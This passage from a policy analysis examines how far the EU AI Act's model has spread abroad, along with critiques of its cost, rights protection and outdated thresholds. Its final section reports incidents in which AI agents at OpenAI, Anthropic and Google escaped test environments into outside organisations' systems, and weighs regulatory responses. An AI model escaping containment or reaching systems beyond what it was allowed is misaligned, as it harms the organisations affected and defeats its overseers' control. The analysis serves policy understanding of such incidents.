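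Korea copied the EU in the sense that its drafters knew the European text and wrote a law with a similar structure, but the Korean law is much weaker. Park writes that Seoul modelled its law on the EU's "with reduced stringency". Bradford's description of the Korean law as a "version" of the EU's is fair as long as nobody takes it to mean that a Korean job applicant has the protection the EU has promised a German one.

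### Other countries and US states

Few other cases have such a detailed record. The table is based mainly on Park's notes from spring 2026, and its judgements about borrowing come from CEPA and Almada.

| Jurisdiction | State of the law | Relation to the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate approved a bill in late 2024; Chamber of Deputies still reviewing it in spring 2026 | Follows its risk classes, but not yet law |
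| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Stalled |
| Peru | Law of 2023; detailed regulation in effect since January 2026 | Follows it in outline, with weak oversight |
| Chile | Chamber of Deputies approved a bill; Senate still reviewing it in spring 2026 | Similar general form; copying unproven |
| Vietnam | Law passed in December 2025, in effect since March 2026 | Similar general form; copying unproven |
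| Japan | Law of 2025 that relies on guidance, without penalties | Went another way |
| Colorado | Law of 2024; start postponed to 30 June 2026 | Borrowed a part |
| California | Law on the most advanced models, in effect since January 2026 | Went another way |

Brazil is probably the most important of the unfinished cases. Almada describes the Brazilian bill as inspired by the EU framework but aiming to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, so a law modeled on the Act need not be weaker than the Act itself. According to CEPA, industry pressure has since weakened some of the bill's provisions on high-risk AI.

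Chile and Vietnam are harder to classify. Park groups them with the EU because they apply one set of rules to many uses of AI, but a government could choose that approach without copying anyone. Vietnam legislated after the EU, which is consistent with copying, but the same would be true of any country that legislated later.

American lawyers see European influence in Colorado's law, although it is framed around consumer protection. California regulates a narrower group, the developers of the most powerful models. Legislators also draw on bills from outside the EU. California's SB 1047 partly inspired Korea's rules for advanced AI, and a Canadian bill that never became law influenced Korea too.

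Norway plans to adopt the AI Act, but as part of its treaty obligations under the EU's single market, so its adoption doesn't count as a Brussels effect. Switzerland, which has no such obligation, chose targeted changes to existing laws. Britain, Singapore, India and Israel have also avoided a general AI law, and China regulates particular applications, such as deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

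### The sceptics' reasons

In a survey for CEPA, Anda Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, apart from Peru, which already had laws. The survey is somewhat out of date, since Canada's bill has lapsed, and it leaves out Chile and Vietnam. The list would still be short with Canada removed and those two countries added.

Bologa gives several reasons why other governments might not copy the Act. It combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in a single law that even EU lawyers struggle to interpret. Companies must spend heavily to comply before they launch anything. And while most governments agree that privacy needs protection, many see more benefit than risk in AI. Mok adds, in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, that countries now want their own language models and AI companies. Governments trying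 to build up a leading national AI company have a reason to regulate it lightly.

In *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, a chapter in an Edward Elgar handbook, Almada (2026) argued that the Act is unlikely to become a "gold standard" because of its peculiar design and the geopolitical climate. Almada also thought most countries might find copying it neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns. Korea's experience supports the point about design. The ministry tried to simplify the EU's division of roles between developers, distributors and deployers, and ended up giving developers duties that only the companies using their systems can properly carry out.

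Crum objects to the whole idea of one regulator setting rules for everyone else. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, he applies Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, which describes governments that face the same problem, don't know what works, try different things and borrow selectively from one another. Their rules may eventually converge on whatever proves effective, or remain different if their circumstances differ. Crum argues that the AI Act suits this theory because it is itself unfinished, leaving much of the detail to later standards and using two strategies, national supervision for most high-risk systems and central supervision for general-purpose models.

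Korea's mixture of European, Canadian, Californian and home-made elements fits Crum's theory better than it fits a simple Brussels effect. However, he thought other countries might well copy the Act's bans, because they are its clearest rules, and would struggle to copy its procedures. Korea copied procedures but not the bans. The theory is also rather easy to satisfy, because almost any outcome between wholesale copying and complete indifference would count as selective borrowing. Its claim that the EU learns as much from others as they learn from it is harder to satisfy. The OECD definition is an example of such learning by the EU, but so far there are few others.

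### The case for EU influence

The sceptics are partly judging the AI Act against the GDPR, which is a very high standard. Without the EU's draft, Korea would probably still have passed an AI law, but it might well have looked more like Japan's. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) maintained that partner countries and even China still often emulate EU rules on emerging technologies. That claim covers more than the AI Act, though, and China's AI rules are not a version of the Act.

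Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, offered a different defence at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026. She said the United States was arriving at similar protections anyway, through state laws and the courts, and that the differences were "not so big" in practice, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). Her American hosts had just launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

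Virkkunen may be right about the direction, but Stan's main American example is a settlement in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook, which has little to do with the AI Act. More importantly, if American courts and states reach similar rules for their own reasons, they aren't copying Brussels, so her argument makes Europe look less isolated but also less influential.

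### Influence through technical standards

Some of the better evidence for European influence comes from outside AI. Claussen (2026), in *International Regulatory Geopolitics*, reviewed a forthcoming study by Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss of African governments' notices to the World Trade Organization. Governments must notify other members when their technical rules depart from international standards, so the notices give some idea of whose standards they use instead. For construction materials, 42% of the notices reported African standards and 26% European ones. For telecoms equipment, more than half reported variations on international standards and 34% African ones. Cernat and Preuss concluded that the EU was ahead of China in both sectors.

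African governments used home-grown construction standards more often than European ones, so Europe's lead over China doesn't mean it sets the rules. It's also unclear how far the result applies to AI. Europe can hardly export AI standards that it hasn't finished. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, reported that ISO and IEC had refused to develop two standards for the AI Act in parallel with the European standards bodies, after those bodies abandoned their usual consensus process to save time. The United States and others opposed European leadership of the work.

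Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) was more hopeful and found European thinking throughout an international statement on AI standards. But the statement's emphasis on trust and on systems that work across borders is too general to be clearly European in origin.

### Whether Europe's delay has spread

Colorado postponed its AI law in August 2025 and the Korean ministry published its narrower draft rules that September, before the Commission proposed its own delay in the Digital Omnibus in November. These dates don't support a simple account in which the Omnibus led other governments to soften their laws. However, Crum's article shows that the Commission was already considering a pause by August, so foreign officials may have expected one. To explain Korea's change, Park cites doubts about the Korean law itself and a wider turn towards lighter regulation,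 including Washington's hostility to AI rules and the collapse of Canada's bill.

Since then Korea has moved in both directions. In November 2026 its national AI strategy committee decided that the government should clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). But in the action plan it completed in February, the committee also told the ministry to rewrite the law so that it protects everyone AI affects, not just its users. That change would bring the Korean law closer to the EU's on the point where they now differ most.

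## Whether the rules harm competitiveness or safety

If the Act's rules spread, their drawbacks may spread too. Some critics say the Act slows companies down, first in Europe and then wherever governments copy its rules. Others think it protects people less well than it is meant to.

### The competitiveness complaint

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the complaint that the rules harm competitiveness in his September 2024 report on the European economy. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* summarises his charges: more than 100 EU laws on technology, over 270 digital regulators across the member states, and nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) moving abroad. The summary also says, wrongly, that Europe has created no company worth more than €1 billion in fifty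 years. Draghi's threshold was €100 billion.

In September 2025, Draghi also joined calls to pause the AI Act. A Commission official told EU lawmakers that month that no overall moratorium was coming (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Two months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

American officials make a similar argument but are more concerned about American companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He cited the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms as examples of burdensome law. Howard Lutnick's tariff offer also mainly targeted digital laws other than the AI Act.

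In a September 2026 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Nagrath argued that American firms carry most of the Act's burden because they supply most of Europe's AI. Seven of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk are American, and only one is European. American chatbots also get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose donors have included large technology companies, so some of its funders would pay the costs it describes.

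Nagrath's main example of the Act's cost is a potential fine for Microsoft. The Act calculates maximum fines from a company's total revenue, which for Microsoft was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while the company expected about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum for banned practices is 7% of total revenue, or $19.7 billion for Microsoft, well above its expected AI revenue. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is below it. Companies risk these fines only if they break the law, so the fines don't measure the cost of complying.

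Nagrath also thinks the Act helps China. Chinese developers sell so little in Europe that they avoid the cost of complying, and they can spend the money on research or on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. But they also give up European sales. An American company that still makes a profit in Europe after paying to comply is better off than if it had stayed away, as its Chinese rival has.

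The argument that the Act puts American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones would be stronger if American companies applied EU rules worldwide, because they would then bear some of the compliance cost in markets outside the EU, such as Lagos and Jakarta. But they extend the rules mainly where doing so is cheap. The argument also counts against the Act on safety grounds only if American labs would use their lead more carefully than Chinese labs would.

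### What copying costs poorer countries

ITIF's paper on the Global South calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It says poorer countries adopt the rules under economic pressure and then lack the money and staff to administer them. Its main cost figures come from studies of other laws.

| Figure in ITIF's paper | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Data costs up 20% compared with US firms | EU firms under the GDPR |
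| Profits down 8.1% on average | European firms under the GDPR |
| Close to $3 million spent per company, 2017–2018 | Medium-sized companies preparing for the GDPR |
| Gross output down 9.1%, productivity down 3.7%, prices up 1.9%, 2013–2018 | South Africa, from restrictions on data flows |
| Gross output down 7.8%, productivity down 3.2%, prices up 1.6%, 2013–2018 | Indonesia, from restrictions on data flows |

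The African and Asian figures are weak evidence even about the GDPR. They cover 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR applied only from 2018, so copying it can't explain much of the damage. The figures also look like model output. Each of South Africa's three numbers is 1.16 to 1.19 times Indonesia's, as one would expect if the researchers had multiplied each country's change in restrictions by the same estimated effects.

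The GDPR figures for European firms are more relevant because they suggest that a broad digital law can be expensive, especially for smaller companies. But the GDPR governs nearly every company that handles personal data, while the AI Act leaves most AI systems unregulated. The Act's costs could therefore be high for a company that sells hiring software and close to nothing for a bakery.

ITIF is more persuasive on whether governments can administer such laws. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% resource gap under the government's plan for 2022–2025. Egypt passed its data protection law in 2020 and still had no authority to enforce it two years later. Enforcing a copy of the AI Act would require both lawyers and people who can examine AI models, and the latter are scarcer. Copying EU law can also create business for foreign firms. In 2021 the number of Western firms selling privacy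 technology in Brazil rose from zero to 17, compared with four Brazilian firms.

The charge of coercion is weaker for the AI Act than for the GDPR. ITIF's main evidence is the EU's control over data transfers under the GDPR, and the AI Act has no equivalent. In Korea, domestic politics also mattered more than pressure from Brussels. ITIF also cites a study in which countries with EU approval for data transfers saw digital trade rise by up to 14%, so even under the GDPR, alignment had benefits as well as drawbacks for some countries.

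### Europe was behind before the Act

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, rejected the idea that strict digital laws explain why Europe trails the United States. She blamed fragmented markets, thin capital markets, bankruptcy law and difficulty attracting talent. A founder in Lisbon has to deal with many national legal systems to sell across the EU, finds fewer investors willing to fund growth, and may face harsher consequences than an American founder if the company fails. Draghi partly agreed with her in his report, also blaming a fragmented single market and a shortage of capital for growing companies.

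The AI Act's timing supports Bradford. According to figures Nagrath cites, American developers produced 40 foundation models in 2024, while European developers produced three. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025, so compliance can't have caused that gap, although uncertainty about the coming law may have put off some investors.

The Act could still widen a gap that it didn't create, and Bradford's explanation gives a reason to expect this. If a Paris start-up already struggles to raise money, the same compliance bill would hurt it more than it would hurt a rival in California. Her article appeared in October 2024, too early to measure any such effect.

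GovAI's study of model launches comes closest to a measurement. Of 375 releases, about 15 more were delayed or withheld in the EU than in the UK, which gives a rough idea of what EU-only rules add. The AI Act is only one of those rules, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it had delayed any model, so its effect on launches up to May 2026 was probably small. Nobody can yet observe the full cost of the high-risk rules.

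### Product safety and fundamental rights

The legal scholars Almada and Anca Radu argue that the Act protects fundamental rights weakly because of the kind of law it is. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. Lawmakers therefore relied on the EU's authority over its single market and borrowed the method of product-safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against technical requirements before selling it.

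An engineer can assess the risk from a robot arm by multiplying the likelihood that it hits a worker by the severity of the injury. That calculation is much harder for the loss of dignity in being watched all day at work. It also fails for harms that are tiny each time but add up, such as a slight bias in software that thousands of employers use. Almada and Radu also object that the Act states its requirements in abstract terms. Developers, and the private bodies that write technical standards, end up deciding what the protection of rights means in practice.

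Almada and Radu fear that a country that models its law on the Act will copy these gaps, and that the EU will then find it harder to fix them by treaty. The treaty they had in mind was the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The convention could have made up for some of the Act's weaknesses, but they argued during the negotiations that the EU was using it to spread the Act's approach.

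The final Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets general principles and has no list of high-risk uses like the Act's, so the EU did not export its whole design. The final Act also goes beyond product checks in places. For example, it requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems.

The evidence from foreign laws is mixed so far. The Korean ministry's focus on "users" leaves job applicants with less protection than the EU promises, while Brazil's drafters set out to strengthen rights. Almada and Radu are probably right that the EU's method is weak, but copying it doesn't commit a country to the EU's level of protection. In many places, the realistic alternative to copying it is a law without penalties, like Japan's, or no AI law.

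### Rules that age

Another objection is that the EU wrote its rules before anyone knew which ones would work, and that their spread could make untested rules law around the world. One example is the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported before enforcement began that the threshold reflected technology two and a half years old. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and as methods improve, developers can build equally capable models that fall below the threshold.

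The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and classify individual models that fall below it. A foreign parliament that copied the threshold would have to keep it up to date itself. Korea chose its own, higher threshold, which suggests that governments can adopt the Act's structure without adopting the EU's guesses.

ITIF also warns that compliance can turn into paperwork. Its best example is again from data protection, where Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 permits for sending data abroad in 2022 and no fines. The same could happen under the AI Act, since many developers of high-risk systems will certify their own compliance. The outcome depends largely on whether a regulator reads the documents and acts on them, which the Commission now has to do for the first time.

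### The AI agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

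The Commission may not have the power to act if a model escapes by accident before its release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so the phrase may not cover an accidental escape.

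Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays two views reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

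The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This position is easiest to reconcile with the exemption if the provider eventually releases the model, because the provider's earlier duties then relate to a product that Europeans can use. It is harder to reconcile if the model never leaves the company. In the OpenAI case, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to the company's technical report, as quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

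Andrš argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) set out several readings of the law that would cover a model used only by its developer's own staff. He also set out objections to them, chiefly a separate exception for scientific research. The law firm Weil tells clients that such models are generally outside the Act unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. Even on Weil's reading, a break-in that exposed people's personal data might bring a model within the law.

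Scannell's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the exemption, while the Commission's seems closer to the purpose of rules on loss of control. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Gori attributed the difficulty to the Act being "product legislation", built around the moment when something goes on sale. Almada and Radu criticised the same design for its treatment of rights. The design may also leave a gap in safety, which other countries would reproduce if they copied the EU's wording.

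If the Commission's view prevails, people outside Europe will benefit too, because a laboratory can't sensibly build a test environment that keeps agents away from European companies but lets them reach companies elsewhere. Containment is about as hard to limit to Europe as any duty under the Act.

Even where the Act applies, regulators may not learn what they need to know. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but might not require reports of future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to submit a required report about another escape, in May.

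The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers began in August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, said the power to pull a model from the market is limited because a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another one.

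The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Both companies would therefore have to answer to an American regulator even if Brussels dropped its inquiry into them, which makes it harder to argue that only the EU imposes this burden.
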